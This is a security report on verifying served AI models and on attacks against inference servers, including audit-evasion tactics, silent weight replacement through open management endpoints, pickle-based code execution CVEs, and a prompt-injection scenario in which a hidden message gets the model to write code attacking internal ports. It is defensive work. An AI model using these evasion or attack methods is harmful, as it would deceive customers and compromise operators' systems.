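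The auditor also needs the right weights to compare against, which customers of a closed model usually don't have. They can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, as Zhou and colleagues note, but this shows only that something has changed.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, language models return some numbers more often than others. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used these patterns to identify models.

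He gave 165 models ten simple tasks, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, in four languages, making 40 combinations of task and language. For each combination, he recorded how often a model gave each answer. He then compared models using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same frequencies and 1 when they share no answers. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

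To verify a service, a customer collects answers from it and from a deployment they trust, and accepts the service if the distance between the two sets of answers is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold rejects more genuine models but accepts fewer false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common.

| Combinations tested | Approximate number of requests | Equal error rate |
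|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An audit with 240 requests costs a few cents at most, so Tarnside could repeat it often. But a 7.3% error rate is too high to justify an accusation. If 50 out of 1,000 services ran the wrong model, the test would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the other 950.

Errors are likely to be more common in practice, because Bruckner's figures come from comparing two halves of data that he collected in the same way. When he compared the same model at different providers, the median distance rose to 0.227 and the test was worse at separating genuine claims from false ones. He also left out models that always reason before answering, because the method needs a direct answer.

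### How a provider could pass the test

A provider that recognises the audit questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Bruckner argues that auditors can prevent this by rewording simple questions endlessly and mixing them with ordinary traffic. The idea is reasonable, but he has not yet tested whether the fingerprint still identifies the model when the questions are reworded.

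A provider could also train a cheap model to copy the expected answers. The model only has to match them on the questions that auditors ask, though Bruckner thinks that matching them on every everyday question would amount to running the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model passed fingerprint tests after fine-tuning.

Partial substitution is even easier to hide. If a provider sends one request in ten to another model, the frequency of each one-word answer shifts by at most ten percentage points, so a fingerprint may barely change. Bruckner's trials did not test this, because the false model answered every request. A provider can also run the correct model during an audit and switch afterwards.

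*AgentProv* proposes testing services that operate tools by recording which tool the model chooses in a set of prepared situations. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its evaluation. Tarnside's assistant chooses between tools, so this test could suit it better than questions about random numbers. However, a provider that recognised the situations could still send them to the genuine model.

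### What audits have found

The mid-2024 audit used model equality testing and found that 11 of 31 endpoints differed from Meta's published weights. The models and services have changed since then, so the audit can't show how common substitution is now.

More recently, in July 2026, Bruckner compared providers through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many providers. He had enough data for 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten of them, the two providers' answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The largest distance, 0.716, was between two providers of a small Llama model, well above the median for unrelated models.

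In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, a riskier part of the market. These resellers offer models such as GPT-5 without the official provider's regional limits and don't disclose where their answers come from. The team found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers.

They tested 24 endpoints at three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. A researcher who used one of these resellers could have published results about the wrong model. The team chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the failure rate isn't an estimate for the other 14 services or for established cloud providers.

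As with the 2024 audit, none of these differences proves intent. Zhang and colleagues say so even where a fingerprint matched a different model from the one being sold, and Bruckner lists updated weights and caching as other possible innocent causes. Tarnside could make disputes easier to settle by writing the exact weights, precision and decoding settings into its contract. An auditor could then compare the service with one known setup instead of allowing for every setup an honest provider might use.

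### Proof from the hardware

A provider can prove which model it runs by using hardware attestation, as the Atlas prototype does for training. The provider loads the model inside a trusted execution environment. Tarnside then checks the processor's signed statement with the chip maker's certificate and compares the digests it contains with the expected ones. The statement has to cover the weights as well as the server software, since genuine software can load any model.

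Zhou and colleagues cite measurements on NVIDIA's Hopper processors in which protected mode slowed most language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models by almost nothing. The main obstacles are that customers can't turn on the protection or check the statement unless the provider lets them, and that they have to trust the chip maker. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected environments.

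Cryptographic proofs reduce the need to trust hardware, but they also require the provider's cooperation. One system in the survey, zkLLM, can prove that a model with up to 13 billion parameters computed an answer correctly, but each proof takes just under 15 minutes, far too slow for Tarnside's customers. Another system, TOPLOC, records compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations, which a verifier can check by repeating the calculations.

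### Signed answers

An attested machine is useful to Tarnside only if that machine produced the answer. A dishonest provider could show a valid statement from one machine and answer from another. Sharif's proposal tries to connect the statement to the answer by having the provider sign a chain of records, linked by digests as in Atlas. The first record describes the training data, and later ones describe the weights, any quantized copy and the deployment.

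The deployment record contains the weights' digest, the hardware statement, and a public key for checking answers. For each request, the server signs the digests of the question, the answer and the weights, together with the time and a number it uses only once. Tarnside could use this signature to detect an answer that somebody had altered in transit or copied from an earlier request.

The signature alone doesn't prove that the named model wrote the answer. If the provider can use the signing key outside the protected environment, it can sign text from any model. The March 2026 version puts the key and the hardware statement in the same record, but doesn't require the hardware to authenticate the key. Signed answers would still give Tarnside evidence for a dispute, because the provider couldn't deny having named a particular model.

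The proposal also only partly closes the quantization gap. Its record of a quantized copy includes the digest of the program that made it, but not the calibration file. As Liu and Tsai point out, a verifier with a different type of processor can't use that digest to recreate the same setup.

Few customers can get this kind of proof today. Zhou and colleagues name Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a production system that combines hardware attestation with published software images. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed each answer to tie it to a model version and its training data. His proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. He revised it in August, but the IETF has not adopted it.

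IETF's *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, which a newer draft has replaced, states that customers currently have to rely on the provider's own account of which model answered. Another IETF draft describes a signed receipt for each answer, with a reference to the hardware's attestation statement. It supports AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX but does not cover attestation of graphics processors.

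## Replacing a model through an open management interface

Inference servers can accept new weights while they run. A caller who reaches the management interface can use this feature to replace a verified model without changing its signed files.

### Why a running server accepts new weights

Restarting a server with a large model is slow, so developers have built several ways to avoid it. If Tarnside sold its assistant to other haulage companies, it could train a small adapter for each one and load the adapters onto a single base model as customers signed up. A company with more models than fit in memory can have its server load a model when a request needs it and remove it afterwards.

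Reinforcement learning requires the most frequent weight updates. During training, inference servers generate answers to practice tasks, a program scores the answers, and a training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The servers then need the new weights to generate the next batch of answers.

SGLang's guide to reinforcement learning describes three ways to deliver new weights to the server. The trainer can save the weights to disk and send the server their path. If both programs share the same GPUs, the trainer can pass the weights in memory. *Efficient RL Training* explains that the trainer then sends only pointers to the weights, so neither program has to copy the data. If the programs run on different machines, the trainer can broadcast the weights over the network.

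The delivery method makes a large difference to update speed. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares methods for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model of about 1 TB. Delivery by disk takes several minutes, an ordinary network broadcast about 50 seconds, and a direct machine-to-machine method from Perplexity about 1.2 seconds.

vLLM has similar commands for receiving weights from a trainer (vLLM, 2026). NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide* explains how to push new weights without a restart in Dynamo, software that coordinates inference servers. NVIDIA labels the guide experimental and tells engineers to send updates directly to each worker's address, so a company that checks callers only at its front gateway would not check these updates.

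### What one request can change

Suppose Tarnside runs SGLang, and a visitor's laptop on the office network sends the server a request to load weights from a different location. The server pauses, loads the new weights, clears the intermediate results it had stored from the old model, and resumes answering.

According to SGLang's *Native APIs*, the new model must have the same architecture and parameter size as the old one. An attacker who knows which open-weight model Tarnside started from can meet this condition by fine-tuning a copy.

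Kubernetes doesn't create a new pod, so the start-up checks don't run again. If the server later restarts, it loads the genuine model from the signed files on disk, and the strange answers stop before anyone has found the cause.

The server's version label can mislead investigators too. SGLang lets the caller attach a label to the new weights, and a separate endpoint changes the label without changing the weights. The server can then report which label applied to each part of an answer. This helps an honest trainer track updates, but the label is only text from a caller, so an attacker can load a false model and label it version 8.

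A digest of the weights in memory is better evidence. *RL Admin Control*, SGLang's guide to its sister project SGLang-Omni, describes an endpoint that computes SHA-256 digests from each array's name, data type, shape and bytes, then combines them into one checksum for each process that holds part of the model. Tarnside could record these checksums just after loading a verified model and compare later ones against them. The checksums wouldn't match the file digests in a signed manifest, and the worker can't answer requests until a full check finishes.

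SGLang-Omni also has a router that sends each management request to every working server behind it, so an engineer, or an attacker who reaches the router, can update all of them with one request.

### Six flaws in SGLang

On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published advisory VU#281278, which describes six flaws in SGLang that Apoorv Dayal reported. Most require no login. The table groups them by what an attacker gains.

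| Flaw | Attacker's gain | Feature at fault | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-15969 | Code execution | Loading an adapter sent inside a request | Attacker can reach the endpoint |
| CVE-2026-15976 | Code execution | Replacing weights from disk | Server loads weights in pickle format from a hostile Hugging Face repository |
| CVE-2026-15971 | Code execution | Optional debugging tool, the "dumper" | Operator has set DUMPER_SERVER_PORT |
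| CVE-2026-15978 | Weight theft | Broadcasting weights to other machines | Operator has set no API keys |
| CVE-2026-15977 | Credential leakage | Endpoint that reports server settings | Operator has set only the admin key |
| CVE-2026-15974 | Local files, secrets and access to internal services | Image addresses in chat requests | Server accepts images |

Two of the code-execution flaws come from loading pickle data. SGLang used a list of forbidden functions to make adapter loading safe, but the list was incomplete, as with the model scanners. When SGLang replaces weights from disk, it can fall back to PyTorch's unrestricted loading mode.

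None of the six entries lists weight replacement as a flaw in its own right. CVE-2026-15969 and CVE-2026-15976 are in endpoints meant to change the model, but the advisory lists them because they let a caller run code. Fixing only the pickle problem would still let anyone submit a clean safetensors file to an open endpoint. For Tarnside, this could be as harmful as running code, since the new model could send false orders to the booking tool.

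The theft flaw is in the broadcasting feature that trainers use. A remote caller can make the server set up a broadcast and send all its weights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) classifies the cause as missing authentication for a critical function. OSV's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026) gives the disk-loading flaw 9.8. The theft flaw scores lower because it lets an attacker read the weights but not change anything. A stolen copy would still make it easier to build a convincing replacement.

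SGLang has an ordinary API key for users and a separate admin key for management. The credential flaw appears when an operator tries to protect the server by setting only the admin key. The settings endpoint then returns API keys and information about the server's TLS key file to callers who have not logged in. Setting both keys avoids the condition in the advisory, but anyone who ran an exposed server with only the admin key should also replace that key.

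In the image flaw, an attacker gives the server an internal address where it expects an image address, and the server fetches whatever is there. This attack, called server-side request forgery, can reach services that a firewall hides from outsiders because the request comes from inside the network. An API key gives little protection if customers' requests can contain image addresses.

When CERT/CC published its advisory, it had not managed to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers, and no patches were available. It advised operators to keep the server away from untrusted networks, restrict access to the vulnerable endpoints and disable any they didn't use.

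### Later versions and a changed default

vuln.today's *Sglang*, a list of the software's known flaws, names 0.5.15 as the last affected version for five of the six. An operator might conclude that version 0.5.16 fixed them all, but later entries make this doubtful.

In October 2026, the list added a flaw in the same debugging tool, CVE-2026-111391, affecting versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. A caller can submit a filter that escapes its restrictions and runs as code during the model's next calculation. vuln.today found no patch from the maintainers. The tool is off by default, so leaving it off removes this risk.

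GCVE's *GHSA-9w53-xr52-mwgj* (2025) describes a flaw in the endpoint that accepts weights from memory in SGLang 0.4.6, also caused by unsafe loading. A public exploit exists, and the maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.5.4. In September 2026, vuln.today listed another code-execution flaw in the same endpoint, CVE-2026-86793, which applies when the operator has configured no keys. SGLang's restricted loader still allowed two built-in Python functions that an attacker could use to reach others.

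A November entry, CVE-2026-127222, finally treats unauthorized model changes as a flaw. In SGLang versions up to 0.5.23, the adapter endpoint from Dayal's report lacked the authorization check used on similar endpoints, so anyone who could reach the port could load an adapter and change the model's behaviour. According to the entry, running code would also require a separate pickle bypass. The maintainers have issued a fix.

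SGLang has also changed how it protects weight updates. According to the current edition of its reinforcement-learning guide, the server rejects these updates unless the operator has set an admin key, and the ordinary API key does not authorize them. The introduction to the June 2026 edition did not state this requirement. The new default is much safer, because an operator who forgets to set the key gets an error message instead of an open endpoint.

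The change covers weight updates, memory controls and pausing, but the guide doesn't list the adapter endpoints, so an operator should test those separately. On a version with the credential flaw, setting only the admin key could expose that key, so the operator should upgrade before applying the new setting.

SGLang-Omni still uses the older approach. Its management endpoints are open by default "for backward compatibility", according to SGLang, and require a key only after the operator sets one.

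A copy of SGLang's settings in Mintlify's *Server Arguments* lists 127.0.0.1 as the default address, so the server accepts connections only from the same machine. But Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* says every serving example in the installation guide changes this to 0.0.0.0, which opens the server to connections on all the machine's network interfaces. Tarnside's planner runs in another pod, so its engineers would also have to change the default to accept outside connections.

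### What vLLM's API key covers

vLLM's security page warns that an API key protects only endpoints whose paths begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. Several powerful endpoints have other paths, so the key does not protect them, though an operator might expect it to cover the whole server.

| Action | Endpoint | Needs the API key | Available by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a chat answer | /v1/chat/completions | Yes | Yes |
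| Request an answer through the SageMaker-style interface | /invocations | No | Yes |
| Load an adapter | /v1/load_lora_adapter | Yes | No |
| Replace the weights | /update_weights | No | Yes, on servers that generate text |
| Pause the server | /pause | No | Yes, on servers that generate text |
| Run internal commands | /collective_rpc | No | No, only in development mode |

The weight-update endpoint is the most serious gap for Tarnside. A caller would also need to set up a channel for sending the new weights, but the endpoint for that is open too. According to vLLM, an attacker who can reach the server could use these controls to change its weights.

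Adapter loading has better defaults, because the operator has to turn on adapter support and set a second option that permits changes at runtime. Once both are on, the ordinary API key protects the endpoint. The task planner needs that key to request answers, so an intruder who took over the planner could also load an adapter. The vLLM project calls runtime loading insecure and advises operators to limit it to trusted administrators.

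The recommended protection is a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests before the model server does and passes on only those the operator has approved. Tarnside's proxy could allow chat requests and block all others. A list of allowed endpoints is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a new vLLM release may add endpoints that nobody at Tarnside knows about.

Plugins can also add endpoints. vLLM loads these plugins only if the operator names them, but it doesn't yet check whether two endpoints share an address. A faulty or malicious plugin could therefore take over the chat address and answer in place of the real model. The proxy would let requests to that address through because it is on the approved list.

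### Loading models in Triton and Ollama

Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, has three modes for controlling which models it loads. In the default mode, "none", it loads everything in its model folder at start-up and rejects later requests to load or remove a model. In "explicit" mode, callers can load and remove models through the management interface, and a load request can include the model's files. In "poll" mode, Triton checks the folder regularly and loads whatever has changed.

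The default mode suits Tarnside best, since a caller can't replace the model and a changed file has no effect until a restart. Explicit mode makes the management interface as sensitive as the model files. Poll mode loads changed files without a management request, so an attacker who can write to the folder doesn't have to wait for a restart. NVIDIA advises against using poll mode in production.

Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers and small servers, handles model management and ordinary questions on the same port. Its "pull" call downloads a model, and its "create" call builds one from existing weights with a chosen template and system prompt. If a caller creates a model under an existing name, programs that request that name get the new model. An attacker could therefore keep the original weights and change only the instructions sent with every question.

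Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default and requires no login for them. The risk begins when it also accepts connections from a network, as it does in Ollama's official container image. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported six problems in Ollama. The maintainers disputed two of them, which concerned pulling a model from an untrusted source and pushing a private model to an outside server. They advised operators to use a proxy to control which endpoints outsiders can reach.

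### ShellTorch

TorchServe, an inference server developed by Amazon and Meta, had a similar problem three years before the SGLang advisory. Its management interface required no login. The documentation described it as open only to programs on the same machine, but Oligo reported in October 2023 that the default configuration exposed it on every network interface.

TorchServe also accepted models from any URL unless the operator restricted which ones were allowed. Anyone who could reach the management port could make the server download a malicious model and run code from it. Oligo found tens of thousands of exposed IP addresses. It used the name ShellTorch for this flaw (CVE-2023-43654) and several related problems.

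TorchServe 0.8.2 added a warning for operators who left the list of permitted addresses open, but it helped only those who read their server's logs. In 2024 the developers began requiring a token by default and turned off model loading through the management interface unless the operator enabled it. Amazon and Meta have since stopped actively maintaining TorchServe.

### Ray's job interface

Ray runs Python programs across many machines, and companies use it to train and serve models. Its job interface is designed to run submitted programs on the cluster, so an attacker who can submit a job can run code there without exploiting a flaw in a file format.

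Researchers reported Ray's lack of authentication in 2023, and it received the identifier CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability, saying that Ray was designed to run inside a controlled network and that operators were responsible for blocking outside access. This position is consistent with Ray's purpose, but it meant that a single firewall mistake left a cluster completely open. Some security scanners didn't report the issue because the CVE entry was disputed.

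In March 2024, Oligo described attacks, which it named ShadowRay, on exposed Ray clusters. The attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners and gained access to passwords and tokens, including Hugging Face tokens. A token with write access could let them replace the models in a company's Hugging Face account, so one open job interface could lead to false models on servers that had never run Ray.

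Oligo reported a second campaign in November 2025. This time the attackers used hijacked clusters to find and infect others. Ray 2.52, released that month, added token authentication but left it off by default, so upgrading without changing the settings still left the job interface open.

### Counting exposed servers

In January 2026, SentinelLABS and Censys reported finding about 175,000 different exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Many appeared only briefly, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. The total therefore doesn't show how many servers were exposed at the same time, and it may have counted a machine more than once if its internet address changed.

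In November 2025, Oligo reported more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers. The two figures can't show which program's users are more careless, because the figures come from different methods and neither report establishes how many servers existed in total.

A scan can show that a port is open, which program appears to be answering and sometimes its version. It can't reliably distinguish a production server from a student's experiment or a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to watch attackers. Researchers can prove that a stranger could replace the model only by trying it themselves, which would mean altering somebody else's system.

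The time between disclosure and attack is also hard to measure. Oligo traced the first ShadowRay campaign to September 2023, so some operators were already under attack when the public vulnerability entry appeared that November. For the SGLang flaws, vuln.today reports no confirmed attacks, but it lists public proof-of-concept code for the credential leak and the original debugging-tool flaw.

The same page gives five of the July flaws scores between 0.1% and 0.7% on EPSS, a system that estimates the chance of exploitation over the next 30 days. For the credential leak, vuln.today attributes the low score to SGLang's small number of users, not to technical difficulty, so the score offers little reassurance to an operator with an exposed server. Internet-wide scans would miss Tarnside's server because it is open only to the office network, but the visitor's laptop can still reach it from there.

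## Forged messages between the machines that run a model

Tarnside's engineers could block the management interface and still leave open the ports that the processes running a model use to send each other work. Many of these processes accept messages from any program that can connect.

### Why one model needs several processes

A model's weights must fit in the memory of the graphics processors that run it. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a server for Ling-2.6-1T, a model whose weights took up 120 GB on each of eight processors. Engineers can split such a model by layers, as vLLM does across Tarnside's two machines. They can also cut each layer into slices, so each processor calculates part of the layer and then exchanges results with the others.

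Some companies also split the work by stage. A model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). During prefill, it calculates a set of numbers for each token and stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to read the prompt again. SGLang can run prefill and decoding in separate processes and send the KV cache between them over the network. A separate encoder process can turn images into numbers for the language model.

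All these processes depend on the messages they receive being genuine. The table shows what a forged message of each kind could do, even if it contained no code.

| Message | Usual sender | Possible effect of a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling order | Coordinating process | A worker runs a request that no customer made |
| Tensors (arrays of intermediate results) | Another worker | The answer changes |
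| KV cache | Prefill process | The model continues from a different prompt |
| Image data | Encoder | The model answers about a different picture |

### From an open socket to control of the server

Many inference servers send these messages with ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. The receiving program opens a socket to accept connections. If it unpickles whatever arrives, the sender can run code on the receiver's machine.

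Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found a flaw of this kind in SGLang and traced it through the program:

1. An operator starts SGLang's server for generating images. The server automatically starts a broker, a background process that accepts batches of requests from other programs.
2. The broker opens a ZeroMQ socket on all the machine's network interfaces. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it.
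3. A program anywhere on a connected network opens a connection. The broker doesn't ask for a key or certificate.
4. The program sends a message, and the broker passes the bytes straight to pickle.
5. Pickle carries out the instructions in the message, including any operating-system command, with all the permissions of the SGLang process.
6. The broker then tries to handle the result as a request and may report an error, but the command has already run.

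One message is enough. If Tarnside ran this server, a visitor's laptop on the office network could take control of it without a password.

Stepansky attributes pickle's popularity to convenience. Pickle can pack almost any Python object, so developers don't have to define a message format and can add a new kind of message without changing the code that sends it.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024 Oligo Security found the same weakness in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. The code used recv_pyobj, a function in ZeroMQ's Python library that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. The danger is easy to overlook because the word "pickle" doesn't appear in the call.

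Oligo then searched other inference servers and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. It also lists Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve as vulnerable. Oligo published the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

Oligo found that developers had copied some of this code from one project to another. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo's evidence doesn't show that vLLM or NVIDIA took the code from Meta, although The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause of the others. The vLLM and NVIDIA programmers may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

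Copying code makes a flaw harder to remove. When vLLM's developers fix their version, SGLang's copy stays vulnerable until someone fixes it too. A tool that checks a company's software against lists of vulnerable packages won't find the copy, because the code appears under SGLang's name.

Oligo also scanned the internet for the bytes that open every ZeroMQ connection. It found thousands of exposed sockets with unencrypted traffic, and some clearly belonged to production inference servers. But many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the scan can't show how many of these machines an attacker could have taken over.

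### What each fix stops

The projects responded in different ways, but most of their fixes dealt only with messages that run code. A receiver also needs protection from well-formed messages sent by an impostor.

| Project | Flaw | Fix | Can a stranger's message still run code? | Does the receiver know who sent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle | No | No |
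| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | New engine by default | Only if the operator selects the old engine | No |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | HMAC on messages | No, without the secret | It knows the sender had the secret |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack instead of pickle | No | No |

JSON stores data as text, and msgpack stores similar data in a more compact form. Neither format has an instruction for calling a function, so reading a malicious message doesn't run code. But an attacker who can reach the socket can still send a valid command in JSON, and the worker can't distinguish it from a legitimate one.

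HMAC protects against forged messages from anyone who lacks the shared secret, provided that the receiver checks the tag before it unpickles the message. It doesn't make pickle safe, because an intruder inside one TensorRT-LLM process has the secret and can tag a malicious message to another process. An eavesdropper could also record a genuine message and resend it later, unless the tag covers a counter or timestamp that the receiver checks.

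Combining a data-only format with authentication would close both gaps. Oligo likewise advises developers to stop using pickle for untrusted data and to add HMAC or TLS to ZeroMQ connections.

Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, but The Hacker News says vLLM avoided the flaw by switching engines and did not fix it. The second description is more useful to operators, because switching back to the old engine for compatibility would also bring back the flaw. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in TensorRT-LLM 0.18.2. When Oligo published, Sarathi-Serve had no patch and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

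### SGLang in 2026

Stepansky's broker flaw is CVE-2026-3059. He found the same mistake, now CVE-2026-3060, in the code that receives data from a separate encoder process. Both are rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but an ordinary text-only server doesn't open either socket, so they affect only servers on which the operator has turned on image generation or the separate encoder.

Stepansky reported the flaws on 4 February 2026. The maintainers didn't reply to him or to CERT/CC, so Orca published its findings in March, when no official patch was available. Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC had written a proposed patch that would make the broker accept connections only from its own machine by default and read messages as msgpack.

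To keep older programs working, the second change still let the broker fall back to pickle whenever msgpack couldn't read a message. An attacker's pickle message would therefore fail as msgpack and go straight to the unsafe function. Stepansky judged this acceptable only because the first change kept remote attackers away from the socket.

CERT/CC revised its advisory on 7 April to say that SGLang 0.5.10 addresses both flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) and *CVE-2026-3060* (2026) both list versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected, although Orca believed the encoder flaw was present in every version with that feature. Orca knew of no attacks using either flaw when it published.

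Upgrading to 0.5.10 didn't secure all of SGLang's internal messages. Stepansky had counted more than 20 places where the program unpickled data, and other researchers soon found more sockets whose data it unpickled. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes CVE-2026-7301, a flaw in the scheduler that hands out image-generation work. GCVE (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.12 as affected, so an operator who had upgraded to 0.5.10 in April was still vulnerable in May.

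CERT/CC says the scheduler listens on all network interfaces by default. Antiproof, which discovered the flaw, says the scheduler follows the server's main address setting, which allows only local connections by default, although SGLang's own serving examples change that setting. An operator can check by listing the addresses the running server listens on.

In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another flaw, CVE-2026-14890. Some models divide their layers into many smaller networks called experts, which SGLang can spread across processors. A backup feature for these experts opened another socket that unpickled messages from anyone. No patch existed at the time.

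By then SGLang's maintainers had started to replace pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still the default. CERT/CC advised operators to set SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC to "false". SGLang's published list of environment variables doesn't include it, so operators need to check the code of their own version to see whether pickle is still on.

### A private address open to every network

An engineer can give a program a private address and still leave it open to other networks, as happened in vLLM with CVE-2025-47277. The flaw was in PyNcclPipe, an experimental option for sending the KV cache between machines. PyNcclPipe moved the cache directly between graphics processors, but it sent control messages over a separate channel and unpickled them.

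Suppose Tarnside's two model machines have a private cable between them and a second connection to the office network. An engineer sets the option `--kv-ip` to the private address, expecting vLLM to accept cache messages only from the other model machine. But the channel uses PyTorch's TCPStore, which listens on every network interface regardless of the address it is given. According to OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service*, the address affected only outgoing connections. The visitor's laptop could therefore connect through the office network and run code on the server.

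PyTorch's developers said this behaviour was intentional. vLLM's developers worked around it in version 0.8.5 by forcing the component to use the private address. The flaw affects versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4. The fix listed in OSV changes who can reach the socket, but the entry doesn't mention replacing pickle, so operators who still run this option should assume that any machine on the private network can run code on the others.

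OSV's severity rating works out to 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) rates the impact as moderate. Both are reasonable, because OSV's rating describes a server with the option turned on, while Red Hat's takes into account how rarely operators turn it on. A server is vulnerable only if the operator uses vLLM's old engine with PyNcclPipe, connects the machine to another network, and relies on --kv-ip to block connections from that network.

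Red Hat also point out that --kv-ip can't separate networks inside a typical Kubernetes pod, because the pod has only one network interface. Tarnside runs vLLM in such pods, so even the corrected option would leave the socket open to other pods in the cluster. The engineers would need a NetworkPolicy, a Kubernetes rule that controls which pods may connect to which. They should then test it by trying to connect from a pod the rule should block.

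### How far an isolated network helps

vLLM's developers don't present these open channels as an oversight. Their documentation still calls communication between nodes "insecure by default" and relies on an isolated network to protect PyTorch's messages, KV cache transfers and the traffic between workers that share a model.

According to vLLM, PyTorch's distributed features send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. PyTorch omits authorization for speed. Workers may exchange results many times for every token, so the delay from even a short check could add up. A firewall avoids that delay because it restricts who can connect without checking each message.

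vLLM recommends blocking every incoming connection except those to the port that receives model requests, and opening the internal ports only to trusted machines. This advice also applies to a model on one machine, since vLLM can use the same PyTorch component there. The optional gRPC interface needs the same protection, because it lets callers who haven't logged in pause the server or start a weight update that the operator has configured.

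This approach is weak because a single hostile program inside the network can send anything to any worker. The model itself could write that program. vLLM offers a demonstration tool that runs the model's Python code in a container, which may be able to reach the internal network. A customer could hide instructions in a message to get the model to write code that attacks PyTorch's ports. Tarnside should therefore block network access from any container that runs the model's code.

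An intruder who controls a worker may also be able to reach the model files. When vLLM uses Ray to run a model on several machines, it copies most of the main process's environment variables to the workers. These can include Hugging Face tokens and cloud storage keys. If Tarnside's engineers had stored the key to the model bucket in one of these variables, an intruder on one worker could use it to overwrite "current", and the false model would remain in place even after the engineers rebuilt the worker. vLLM lets operators list variables that it should not copy.

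A network rule doesn't cover shared folders either. vLLM loads compiled code and other files from its cache folder without checking their integrity, and loading some of the file formats can run code. If Tarnside's two machines shared a cache folder to start faster, anyone who could write to it could take over both machines.

Operators who need more than isolation can add encryption from outside vLLM. vLLM's suggested options are IPsec, which protects traffic between machines at the network level, or a helper program that runs beside each process and handles mutual TLS. Both can keep out a machine that lacks the right key, but they don't keep out a captured worker, because it already has the key.

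### Changing another customer's request

In 2024 researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz showed how a forged internal message could affect other customers of Replicate, a shared service that runs models its customers upload. The Hacker News' *Replicate AI Service* (2024) explains that the uploaded model packages can contain code, so an attacker could upload a malicious model and use it to reach other customers' data.

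The researchers targeted a shared Redis database server that held the queue of waiting requests. Cyber Security News reports that they got past its login by injecting their own commands into network traffic. Existing queue entries were hard to edit in Redis, so they had the server run a short script that removed a chosen customer's request from the queue, changed it and put it back.

The script replaced the webhook, the address where Replicate sends a finished result, with the address of a server the researchers controlled. They could then read the result and potentially alter it before the customer received it. Wiz said an attacker could have gained access to the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers.

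Signing the model would not have prevented this, because the customer called the genuine service and the genuine model answered. Encrypting the connection to Redis with TLS would have made injected commands fail. Replicate could also have put an HMAC on each request before queuing it, so that a worker would reject any request whose webhook had been changed. The HMAC key would have to stay out of both Redis and the containers that run customers' models. An attacker with access to the queue could still delete requests.

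A customer of a shared server can sometimes change another customer's result without access to the internal network. vLLM lets a caller attach an identifier to an image and uses it to look up the image in its cache, which saves the time needed to hash the file. If two callers use the same identifier for different images, vLLM uses the image it received first for both callers.

Suppose Tarnside's customers send photographs of damaged crates, and the planner uses the booking number as each image's identifier. Someone who knows another customer's booking number could cache a picture of an undamaged crate under that number. When that customer sends a photograph, the model would assess the wrong crate. vLLM advises callers to use random identifiers, or to leave them out so that it hashes each image itself.

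## Authenticating services and limiting what each may do

Most attacks on a running inference server begin at a port that accepts commands from any program that can connect. Tarnside can block unauthorized programs by giving each of its services an identity, checking that identity on every connection, and listing the requests each service may make.

### A mutual TLS connection step by step

Before Tarnside's gateway passes a customer's message to the task planner, it asks the model whether the message is spam. If the gateway and the inference server use mutual TLS, they identify themselves to each other first:

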